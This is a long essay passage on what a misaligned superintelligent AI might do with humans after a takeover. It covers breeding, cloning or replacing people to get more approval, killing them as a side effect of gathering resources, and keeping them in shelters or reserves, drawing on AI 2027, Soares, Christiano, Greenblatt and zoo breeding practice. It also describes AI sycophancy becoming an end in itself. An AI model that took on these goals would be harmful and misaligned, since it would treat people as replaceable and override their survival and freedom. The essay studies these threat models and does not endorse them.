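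Most of these properties would not give an AI a reason to keep people. Calm, obedient people who eat little are easier to look after, but an AI that only wanted to avoid trouble and expense could do without people. Specialized skills would matter only if the AI had a use for human labor. An AI would select for such traits only if it already wanted people for some other purpose. That purpose could be approval or companionship, which seem to require someone to give them.

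An AI might come to value approval because developers train it by rewarding behavior that people like. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues, much as Boudry does, that this training makes AI systems submissive and sycophantic, with no wish to enslave or exterminate anyone. That may be right about domination, but a system that had come to value people being pleased as an end in itself could still want people who were easier to please. Pleasing people can also harm them. The same paper notes that some chatbot users have become paranoid or psychotic, or have killed themselves, after a chatbot encouraged their worst ideas.

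*AI 2027* suggests how an AI could come to want approval for its own sake. Impressing and flattering people helps the AI complete many of its tasks. At first it does this to be a helpful assistant, but working out each time that impressing people serves that goal uses computing power and sometimes gets in the way. Further training gradually removes the reasoning and leaves the habit, so the AI now wants to impress people whether or not this helps anyone.

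In the story's darker ending, the AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. By 2035 it has covered the Earth with laboratories and datacenters, and some of the buildings contain engineered creatures that are "to humans what corgis are to wolves". They sit in something like an office all day, looking at reports of the AI's progress and excitedly approving of everything. The story describes them in a single sentence, and its only explanation is that they satisfy some of the AI's drives.

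The AI in the story killed people because it wanted the land they were living on, and it kept their genomes and scans of many of their brains. If it valued only the approval, it lost nothing it cared about by killing them first and later making similar but more enthusiastic creatures.

### Why the AI might change or replace people

The general argument has three premises: the AI wants as much as it can get of some property, existing people have that property imperfectly, and an altered or artificial being could supply more of it with the same resources. The AI would therefore alter or replace people.

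In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares make the fullest case that an AI that valued a human property would rarely find humans the most efficient way to get it. They use symmetry as their example because people are less sentimental about it than about art or truth. Human bodies are symmetrical, but an AI that valued symmetry could make far more symmetrical things out of the same atoms. Even if its idea of symmetry ranked humans very highly, it could do better by repeatedly cloning the most symmetrical person alive, or by engineering improved people. It would also want to store these people using few resources, probably in farms.

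Farmers already treat animals this way. They choose which cattle mate because their profits depend on the calves. Several companies are trying to make beef without cows. Egg producers put hens in miserable conditions because that was the cheapest way to get eggs. The pressure to treat hens better comes from people who care about hens, and a desire for eggs alone would never have produced it.

The incentive could be strong. Suppose an AI values hours of enthusiastic approval, and an ordinary person supplies one hour a day and costs $5,000 a year to keep. An engineered creature that approved for all 16 of its waking hours, and was small enough to cost half as much, would supply 32 times as much approval per dollar.

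The next step is to do without living creatures. Riders might have done this if they could have bought the artificial horses that Yudkowsky and Soares imagine on the If Anyone Builds It website. Their book tells a similar story about people, in which developers train a chatbot called Mink to keep users chatting. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* summarizes four versions. In the simplest, Mink becomes superintelligent, cages people and forces them to chat day and night and say how delighted they are. In the second, it turns out to prefer artificial chat partners, so it kills everyone and makes some. In the third, nonsense strings excite it more than any conversation, so it has its artificial partners send it those forever. In the last, it prefers angry partners to happy ones.

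People survive in the simplest version only because nothing else satisfies Mink. Yudkowsky and Soares call that version a toy example and expect a real AI's preferences to have many complications. If they are right, the property an AI would value would be hard to predict, and a list like the one on LessWrong would probably leave it out.

### What breeders did to dogs

Dogs show what can happen to a population that keepers breed for looks and temperament. Humans kept by an AI could fare worse, since many dog owners love their dogs and an AI might not love the humans it kept.

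*The effect of inbreeding, body size and morphology on health* compared dog breeds using insurance records of illness. Average inbreeding was 0.24, just below the figure for puppies whose parents are full siblings. More inbred breeds needed more veterinary care, as did larger breeds and those with flat faces. By the earlier formula, inbreeding of 0.24 raises the frequency of a recessive condition from 1 in 10,000 to about 25 in 10,000. *The Association between the Abundance of Homozygous Deleterious Variants and the Morbidity* links breeds' need for veterinary care to harmful gene versions that the dogs carry in two copies. In the earlier example with 1,000 women and 1,000 men, people would reach the same level of inbreeding in about eleven generations if a keeper bred only from the tallest 1 percent of each sex.

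Inbred dogs also tend to die younger. In *Investigating the relationship between inbreeding and life expectancy in dogs*, mongrels lived 12.8 years on average, crossbreds 11.2 and purebreds 11.1. Compared with purebreds, the risk of death was 39 percent lower for mongrels and 17 percent lower for crossbreds. An earlier study of 23,535 dogs at North American veterinary hospitals found a similar gap, with median ages at death of 8.5 years for mixed breeds and 6.7 for purebreds. Crossing two breeds should remove much of the inbreeding in one generation, yet the crossbreds in the first study lived hardly longer than purebreds on average. Differences in size or care may explain part of the gap.

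Breeders could have avoided some of this harm. Inbreeding was low in a few recent crosses, such as the Australian Labradoodle, and in some old local types, such as the Danish-Swedish Farmdog, which shows that a breed can have a consistent appearance without being inbred. High inbreeding in other breeds comes from small numbers of founders and from registries that admit only the offspring of registered dogs. An AI that could read every genome could avoid most recessive disease if it wanted to.

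The short skull that buyers like in flat-faced dogs also crowds the airway, so better record-keeping would not help these dogs. Breeding for calmness avoids this problem, since a calm dog can have a skull of any shape. But choosing calm parents from a small closed population increases inbreeding just as fast as choosing parents for their looks.

Many dog owners buy flat-faced puppies even though they pay the vet's bills and feel sorry for a dog that struggles to breathe. An AI that valued people's approval would have less reason than these owners to mind poor health. Sickness would matter to it only if sick people approved less, and it could then select people who stayed enthusiastic in pain.

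### Would the AI breed people at all?

Suppose the AI wants people to be enthusiastic about its work, and enthusiasm follows a bell curve with a heritability of 0.4. If only the most enthusiastic 20 percent of each sex have children, the next generation will be 0.56 standard deviations more enthusiastic on average. The gains would shrink a little after that, as they did for height, and total about 4.7 standard deviations after ten generations. The average person would then be more enthusiastic than all but about one person in a million today. At 25 years a generation, this would take 250 years, and 80 percent of the people in each generation would have no children.

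Cloning would be much faster than breeding. The most enthusiastic of eight billion people would be more than six standard deviations above average. That person's clones would average only about 2.5 above, because they wouldn't inherit the upbringing and luck behind part of the original's enthusiasm, but breeding would take five generations to achieve as much. An AI that could identify the relevant genes could instead clone the person with the best set of them and gain about four standard deviations in one generation. Both figures assume that the bell curve holds for very rare people, which it may not.

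Genetic engineering could go beyond any combination of genes that now exists. *Are we the Wolves now?* expects an AI with full control of reproduction to use gene editing, laboratory-made eggs and sperm, and artificial wombs to bypass generations of breeding. The AI might begin gently, by encouraging certain couples to marry and offering genetic changes as protection against disease. One reply to the post adds that an AI could also condition living people with rewards and punishments. That would take weeks or years instead of centuries, and it would work on adults. Penrose had made a similar point against the eugenicists about the effect of better surroundings.

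Software would be faster still. A chatbot can already produce enthusiastic praise using very few resources, so the substitute (*s* in the earlier formula) takes far fewer resources than keeping anyone alive. An AI would make creatures like those in *AI 2027* only if software could not satisfy it but something partly human could. An AI might have such preferences, but there is no particular reason to expect it.

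Galton defined eugenics to include every influence that improves a population's inborn qualities. By that definition, an AI that bred, cloned or engineered people for enthusiasm would have a eugenic aim, if we let the AI decide what counts as an improvement. But most eugenicists thought they were helping their own nation or race, while this AI would be more like a dog breeder who likes a certain kind of face. Its method would resemble the eugenicists' only if it chose which people became parents, which a superintelligence would seldom need to do. "Eugenics" therefore describes the AI's aim better than its method, and it would not describe even the aim if the AI could get what it values from something other than people.

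### Properties that selection would destroy

Some properties, such as independence, cannot be obtained by selective breeding. A keeper could breed people for stubbornness, but independence also means that nobody else decides how you live, and people are not independent if a keeper decides whether they may have children.

The AI might also value sincere approval. Praise is informative only if the person might have withheld it, so the AI would learn nothing about its work from a creature designed to approve of everything. An AI that wanted to do good research would do better to keep some critics. Much depends on whether training made the AI value good work or only signs of it, such as praise. The training in *AI 2027* rewards what looks good to the AI's overseers, and an AI that came to value only those signs could get them from a creature that always approves.

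Natural variety is a harder case. Selection makes people more alike, and a population as inbred as the average dog breed has lost about a quarter of its original genetic variation. But dogs as a species vary enormously, because breeders wanted different things from different breeds. An AI could likewise divide people into many breeds and produce more visible variety than exists now, so it would fail only if it wanted variety that nobody had planned.

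An AI that valued natural human variety would have a good reason not to choose the parents. But it might still limit people's freedom by forbidding them to select their own embryos, since their choices would also reduce that variety.

*Are we the Wolves now?* ends by asking whether the AI would let a few wolf packs survive in the wild. A breeder has a practical reason to keep some unselected stock, because it may later need traits that it has bred out. But stored genomes would serve the same purpose, and in *AI 2027* genomes and brain scans are all that remains of humanity.

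### An AI that wanted people as they are

The replacement argument fails if the AI wants existing people in particular, because no substitute would have the property it values. Museums don't repaint old pictures to improve them, and an AI might regard humanity the same way.

In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI that wanted to preserve people would have many other preferences, and that these would interfere with preserving them. Humans who love nature might still remove mosquitoes that kill children, or give anesthetics to animals that parasites are eating alive. Similarly, an AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably also want to edit them. If it cared about "free people getting what they want", it might still hold everyone to the values of the 2020s for thousands of years, or let people change but steer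 the changes to suit its own tastes.

The examples show that someone can want both to preserve something and to change it, but they don't show which desire would win, since that depends on how strong each one is. Someone who loved wild places enough might put up with the mosquitoes. Yudkowsky and Soares argue more convincingly that only a few of the many ways of caring about people would leave people as they are, and that developers who barely understand their systems are unlikely to produce one of these by chance.

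Cost is another reason to doubt the replacement argument. *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026) expects that keeping humans happy would cost a sufficiently advanced AI almost nothing. At $5,000 per person per year, keeping eight billion people would cost $40 trillion a year, about a third of what the world economy now produces. If the economy doubled ten times, the same amount would be about 0.03 percent of annual output.

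Whether the low cost would protect people depends on how much of the property the AI wants. If eight billion people each gave an hour of approval a day, an AI that needed only a million hours a day would have no reason to redesign anyone. An AI that wanted as much approval as possible, however rich it was, would still get 32 times more from the engineered creatures for the same money. So the replacement argument applies mainly to an AI whose desire for some property has no limit.

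### Would it matter if the people were content?

An AI could also make people who didn't mind their situation. *Are we the Wolves now?* suggests that people bred for calm and good health might suffer far less than we do, and notes that dogs are generally happier in captivity than wolves. It says the objection that these people would be mere pets or livestock has emotional appeal but is harder to defend logically.

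The philosopher Robert Sparrow offered such a defense in 2023. He drew on a republican theory of freedom, in which one person dominates another if they can interfere in the other's choices without having to answer to the other's interests, even if they never do. A kind owner's dog may run around the house all day, but only as long as the owner allows it. Sparrow concluded that people living under a friendly superintelligence would be unfree in the same way. They could not effectively contest its decisions or overthrow it, so their safety would depend entirely on what it wanted. He also expected them to pander to it, as pets do to their owners, in case it stopped being friendly. An AI that wanted approval would therefore get plenty of it without breeding anyone, though much of it would be insincere.

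The philosopher Morgan Luck replied that this loss of freedom might not be so bad. *Freedom, AI and God* (Luck, 2024) compares a friendly superintelligence to a god. Luck argues that our reduced freedom would not make such an AI bad for us, provided that the AI gave people as much freedom as it could while keeping the ability to interfere for good reasons. He explains in Charles Sturt University's *Super-AI* that he does not claim such an AI would be good for us.

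Luck's reply may work for the friendly AI that Sparrow had in mind, but it does not cover an AI that breeds people for their enthusiasm. Such an AI would interfere with their most private decisions to get more of something it liked, not to maximize their freedom. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, compares the republican objection to having a master with that of the philosopher Niko Kolodny, who objects to one person's being subordinate to another without tying this closely to freedom. On Kolodny's view, someone could accept everything Luck says about freedom and still object to living as a pet.

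Allen and von Essen reply differently in *Neo-Republicanism as a Route to Animal Non-Domination*, arguing that animals could live with humans without being dominated by them, as members of a shared political community. If so, pets need not be dominated. But someone has to enforce the rules that protect a pet from its owner, and nobody could enforce them against a single superintelligence. The idea is more promising if several AIs could hold one another to such rules.

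Breeding people to be content would also make domination harder to detect. Republican theorists use the rough test of whether people can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery. The test works because people usually have a fairly accurate sense of where they stand with others. If a keeper had bred people to feel at ease with it, they would pass the test however much power it had over them.

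The contentment of later generations also wouldn't help the people the AI prevented from having children. These people would make up four-fifths of every generation in the ten-generation scheme, and those in the early generations would be much like people today. A doctor in North Carolina sterilized Elaine Riddick, and she would have been no better off if other women's grandchildren had grown up calm and happy.

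## If the AI valued neither

An AI that had no use for people's work and liked nothing about them might kill everyone because they were in its way, or kill them but keep their genomes and scans of their brains. It might also let people live for another reason, such as a slight concern for beings that already exist or a reward it expected from someone else. There would be births to control only if people lived, and even then the AI might not control them.

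### When nobody is left

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that an AI completely indifferent to people would kill them as a side effect of gathering resources. The Earth would freeze if the AI enclosed the sun to collect its light, so people would not be safe even though the sun holds far more energy than anything on Earth. The AI could also gain energy by burning living things, as long as they yielded more than it took to collect them. Soares adds that people who had built one superintelligence could build another, and that killing them would be easier than guarding against this.

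An AI that valued neither numbers nor traits would have no policy on reproduction. A keeper can set a population ceiling of zero by preventing births and waiting for the living to die, as many American farmers probably did with their horses around 1940. But the youngest people could live for another eighty or a hundred years, and an indifferent AI would have no reason to wait.

An AI that kept only records would not control births either, unless it later used the records to make people. In *AI 2027*, the AI keeps its scans of people's brains "for future study or revival". If it revived anyone, it would have more control than any slaveholder or government has had, because it would decide how many people to make and which records to use, and there would be no parents to refuse. Zoos already store cells and tissue from endangered animals. Researchers have cloned Przewalski's horses and black-footed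 ferrets, choosing individuals whose genes were valuable to the population (Van Oosterhout, Helsen and colleagues, 2026, *Genomics‐informed management of ex situ populations*).

### The price of sparing people

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied to Soares in a comment that the AI would gain very little by killing everyone. He guessed that it would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. The main drawback of sparing people would be delay, since building factories as fast as possible would wreck the climate. Keeping the Earth livable might slow the AI by about a month. With so little to gain, even a tiny preference for or against human survival would matter more than the resources. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about 100 dollars a year, and Christiano pointed out that people willingly spend far more on protecting nature, or on respecting gods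 they are fairly sure don't exist.

He thought an AI's preferences would probably be messy, and it could easily come to care a little about the civilization that had made it. Others might also reward it for sparing people. Humans who had kept control of their own AI could run simulations in which an AI wrongly believed it had won, and give it resources if it treated people kindly. An AI that could not rule out being in such a simulation might spare people just in case, since doing so would take few of its resources. It might also meet aliens who wanted humans to survive and would offer it something in exchange.

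How the AI treated births would then depend on what the buyer wanted. A buyer who wanted humanity unchanged would give it a reason to avoid selection. A buyer who paid for each living person would put it in Jefferson's position, where it would profit from every child who was worth more than they cost to keep. A buyer who wanted only brain scans would give it no reason to allow births.

Soares replied that his post was only about an AI that did not care at all. He thought it moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about something like humans, but he expected it to build an improved copy of humanity, as in the replacement argument. Christiano had also suggested that an AI might help distant agents it could never meet because they reasoned as it did. Soares said this had always seemed like "mumbojumbo" to him, but he found it plausible that an AI would store people's brain states and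 sell them to aliens. He did not rule out a small future for humanity in an alien zoo or on an asteroid turned into a computer, but he thought this mattered little compared with losing the rest of the universe.

Another commenter addressed the danger that people would build a rival superintelligence. An AI could give every person several superintelligent guards, because running them would take few resources compared with feeding the person. If so, fear of a rival is a weak reason for a secure AI to kill everyone. The guards could also detect every pregnancy, so a birth limit would be much easier to enforce than Romania's rules on births were.

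Ryan Greenblatt, who works at the AI safety group Redwood Research, gave odds in the discussion of Soares's post that implied a one in three chance of human extinction if an unaligned AI took over. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he lowered this to about one in four and expected about half of the people alive at the time to die.

Greenblatt put the chance that the AI would have at least a small motive to keep people alive at about 85 percent, and the chance that such a motive would not be enough at about 20 percent. The AI might be too impatient to accept a delay, might be racing rival AIs to build industry, or might never get around to such a minor task. After allowing for the chance of a stronger motive, he put the risk of extinction from industrial growth at 15 percent. He added about 5 percentage points for the takeover itself and 4 for an AI that actively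 wanted to kill people or change them so much that it amounted to killing them.

He called the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative, and others have disagreed with his numbers. One reader gave at most a 10 to 15 percent chance that the AI would care even slightly, arguing that developers who could give an AI real concern for humans would probably have prevented the takeover too. Levin expects either relatively few deaths or extinction. He thinks people would fight back, so they would be unlikely to die merely as a by-product of spreading factories.

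Greenblatt also considers how an AI with only a small motive to keep people alive would do it. Preserving the Earth would probably take less than a billionth of its resources, but it would use even less by boiling the oceans and keeping people in a shelter. Scanning their brains and running them as software might take only a trillionth. The less an AI cared, the more likely it would be to choose one of the options that used fewer resources, and a shelter would have room for only a limited number of people.

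### Valuing people or something about them

Christiano argues that a slight concern could be enough to save people, while Soares doubts that the concern would be for actual people. In *Rescuing conservatism*, the philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) defended a bias toward keeping valuable things that already exist, even when something better could replace them. In a passage quoted in *Conservatisms about the Valuable* (Nebel 2021), Cohen considers someone who happily destroys a fine statue to make a slightly better one. This person treats the first statue as a mere container for beauty.

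An AI that valued only approval would treat people in the same way, and would always prefer a creature that approved more enthusiastically. An AI that valued the people themselves would not accept such a creature as a substitute, because the creature would not be one of those people.

Selective breeding only changes which children are born and doesn't benefit people already alive, so a keeper that cares only about those people gains nothing by choosing parents. For this keeper, *b* is zero in the earlier formula for a child's value, where *b* is the extra value of a child with more of some trait.

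The value of an ordinary child, *a*, may also be zero or negative. Cohen's bias favors things that already exist or will exist whatever anyone does, so it gives no reason to create anyone new. An AI with only this bias could keep all living people comfortable and allow no more births.

Cohen's bias wouldn't protect later generations from selection either. In *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review of a collection that includes Cohen's essay, Bader (2013) imagines a thing that is certain to disappear and be replaced by one of two successors. The bias gives no reason to prefer either successor. The same is true when a keeper chooses which of two possible children will be born. Cohen also thought people should accept some things as given instead of shaping them. That idea does count against selection, but he discussed it only briefly.

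The bias is also limited. On Bader's reading, Cohen would allow someone to replace *x* with *y* if

*y* − *x* > Δ

where Δ is the extra weight that *x* gets for being the particular thing it is. In the last section's example, an engineered creature supplied 32 times as much approval as a person for the same money. If the AI counts the person's approval as 1, it will keep the person only if Δ is at least 31. A slight concern for people would therefore not save them from an AI with a strong desire for approval. If the AI wants nothing from people, the concern only has to outweigh the value of the resources they use, which may be tiny.

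Nebel thinks Cohen's bias covers too much, since nobody has a reason to prolong a pleasant sensation when a better one is available. He proposes limiting it to valuable beings for whom things can go well or badly, and basing it on concern for their good. An AI with this concern would have to consider whether having children was good for the people it kept. A ban on births would harm those who wanted children, and the AI would have to weigh that harm against the drawbacks of a larger population.

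### How zoos decide which animals breed

Zoos show that a keeper can control births closely without wanting labor or any particular trait. Conservation breeding aims to preserve a population's existing genetic variety. According to *Continued collaboration of ex situ and in situ programs is critical*, the generally accepted goal is for captive animals to keep 90 percent of the wild population's genetic diversity for 100 years. Van Oosterhout and colleagues explain that the first European programs, in the 1980s, aimed for 200 years.

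Small populations lose variety by chance, because a parent passes on only half of its gene copies to each of its young. If *N*ₑ is the effective population size, the share of the original diversity left after *t* generations is, on average,

(1 − 1/(2*N*ₑ))^*t*

An AI that wanted to preserve human variety would have a reason to choose the parents if there were only a few hundred people. In a population of billions, the loss of variety would be negligible.

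Zoos choose parents by *mean kinship*, which is an animal's average kinship with the whole population. The kinship of two animals is how inbred their young would be. An animal with a low mean kinship has few relatives and probably carries genes that few others have, so managers give it priority for breeding. They may not let an animal with many relatives breed, even if it is healthy.

The Association of Zoos and Aquariums (AZA) set out one such program for the river hippopotamus in its *Population Analysis & Breeding and Transfer Plan* (2014). There were 98 hippos at 37 institutions in the United States, Canada and Mexico, and the target was 101. Keeping the number steady required three or four births a year. AZA recommended four females for breeding, though only two pairs could be ready within a year, and marked nearly every other animal "do not breed". It said some of the animals it held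 back were genetically valuable and might be needed later. The recommendations were voluntary, and births had averaged only 2.1 a year over the previous decade.

Average kinship was 0.0528, so the hippos had kept 94.72 percent of their founders' diversity. Their effective population was about a third of the actual one, or 34 animals at the target size, and a generation lasted about 16 years. By the formula, they would keep 91 percent of their remaining diversity over the next century, or 86 percent of the original. That matches AZA's projection and falls short of 90 percent. All these figures are rough, because AZA knew only 55 percent of the hippos' pedigree.

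Because human generations are longer, a human population could meet the same standard with fewer members. A century is about four generations of 25 years. If the effective population were again a third of the actual one, a population that began with about 60 unrelated people and stayed that size would keep 90 percent of the diversity for 100 years. Keeping that much for 10,000 years would take about 5,700 people. An AI that wanted only to preserve human genetic variety could therefore do without nearly everyone now alive, and it could keep even fewer people if it stored eggs and sperm.

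These small populations might not be healthy. In simulations by van Oosterhout and colleagues, the harm from inbreeding peaked about ten generations after the founding of a captive population, and the animals never fully regained the fitness of their wild ancestors.

The four marks of a keeper's aim can't distinguish eugenics from conservation breeding. Zoos also stop particular animals from breeding, choose the males, keep detailed pedigrees and may have no room for an ordinary newborn. But eugenicists wanted some traits to become more common, while zoos try to preserve a small population's variety by keeping every gene about as common as it was. To tell the two apart, one has to know whether the keeper favors parents for their traits or for having few relatives.

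### Marius

On February 9, 2014, Copenhagen Zoo killed a healthy 18-month-old giraffe named Marius with a bolt gun. Staff dissected him in front of visitors, including many children, and fed the meat to the lions. In *Giraffe Killing at Copenhagen Zoo Sparks Global Outrage*, Smith (2014) reports that Bengt Holst, the zoo's scientific director, said Marius's genes were already well represented in the European breeding program and the zoo's herd had no place for him. The program had agreed to his death.

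Mads Frost Bertelsen, the vet who killed Marius, told ScienceNordic that nothing was wrong with him. He said other giraffes were "better in a genetic perspective", and the giraffe population was doing so well that the zoo could not find Marius another home. Yet wildlife parks in Britain, Sweden and the Netherlands had offered to take him, and Yorkshire Wildlife Park had room for another male. Holst also rejected castration and contraception, because he thought Marius's place would be better used for a giraffe with rarer genes.

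The zoo had nothing to gain from a giraffe's labor and was not trying to breed calmer or prettier giraffes. But it valued Marius mainly for his genes, which other giraffes already carried. Cohen would say it treated him as a container. *Individuals Matter* describes a related objection from people who want to abolish zoos, that captive breeding ignores each animal's right to bodily integrity.

Most zoos avoid this kind of outcry by preventing births. In *Aging populations threaten conservation goals of zoos*, Meireles, Hahn-Klimroth and colleagues (2026) studied 774 mammal populations in European and North American zoos from 1970 to 2023. Better care had let animals live longer, but the zoos had not gained much space. Many used hormonal contraception or castration, or separated males from females. The share of old animals rose throughout the period. By 2023, the share of females breeding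 was falling in about half of the North American populations and two-thirds of the European ones.

This also has a drawback for the animals. Marcus Clauss, who led a University of Zurich policy statement on the subject, says adults without young lose "one of their most basic evolutionary drives". Contraception can make it harder for an animal to breed later. Meireles and colleagues, including Clauss and Bertelsen, recommend more births among animals in their prime. They accept that zoos would then have to find more space, send animals elsewhere or kill some of them.

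### A ceiling or a reserve

An AI could also keep people without managing them, for example by setting aside part of the Earth and stopping its own machines from entering. Meireles and colleagues note that predators, disease and crowding often kill wild animals early and keep their numbers in line with the available food and space. People in such a reserve could also limit their own births, and in many countries couples already have fewer than two children on average.

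Whether the AI capped the human population would depend partly on how much room it was willing to give people. Suppose their upkeep takes a billionth of its resources at first, and the population grows by 1 percent a year while the AI's resources stay the same. After about 2,100 years, people would need all of those resources. An AI with only a slight concern for people would stop the growth long before then, but it would not have to control births. It could fix the borders of the reserve and let the inhabitants decide what to do when land or food ran short.

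The AI's choice would then depend on whether it cared what happened to the people inside. If it had only decided not to kill them, it could ignore a famine. If it cared about their welfare, it would have a reason to prevent one, perhaps by limiting births. The limit could apply regardless of people's traits, as most of China's birth limits did. An AI that cared more about people could therefore control them more, unless it also cared about their freedom to decide. If aliens were paying it to preserve humans living as they had before, it would probably interfere as little as possible.

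The effort of supervision would matter too. A very small motive might lead the AI to leave some land alone but not to manage millions of families. In a shelter, where it already had to supply the air, food and beds, counting the people would take almost no extra effort.

If the AI capped the population, medical care that lengthened lives would reduce the number of births it could allow, as it has in zoos. In a steady population, the number of births a year equals the total population divided by the average lifespan. A shelter for a million people who lived to 80 could allow 12,500 births a year. If the AI extended their lives to 1,000 years, it could allow only 1,000 births a year, and it could allow none if nobody died.
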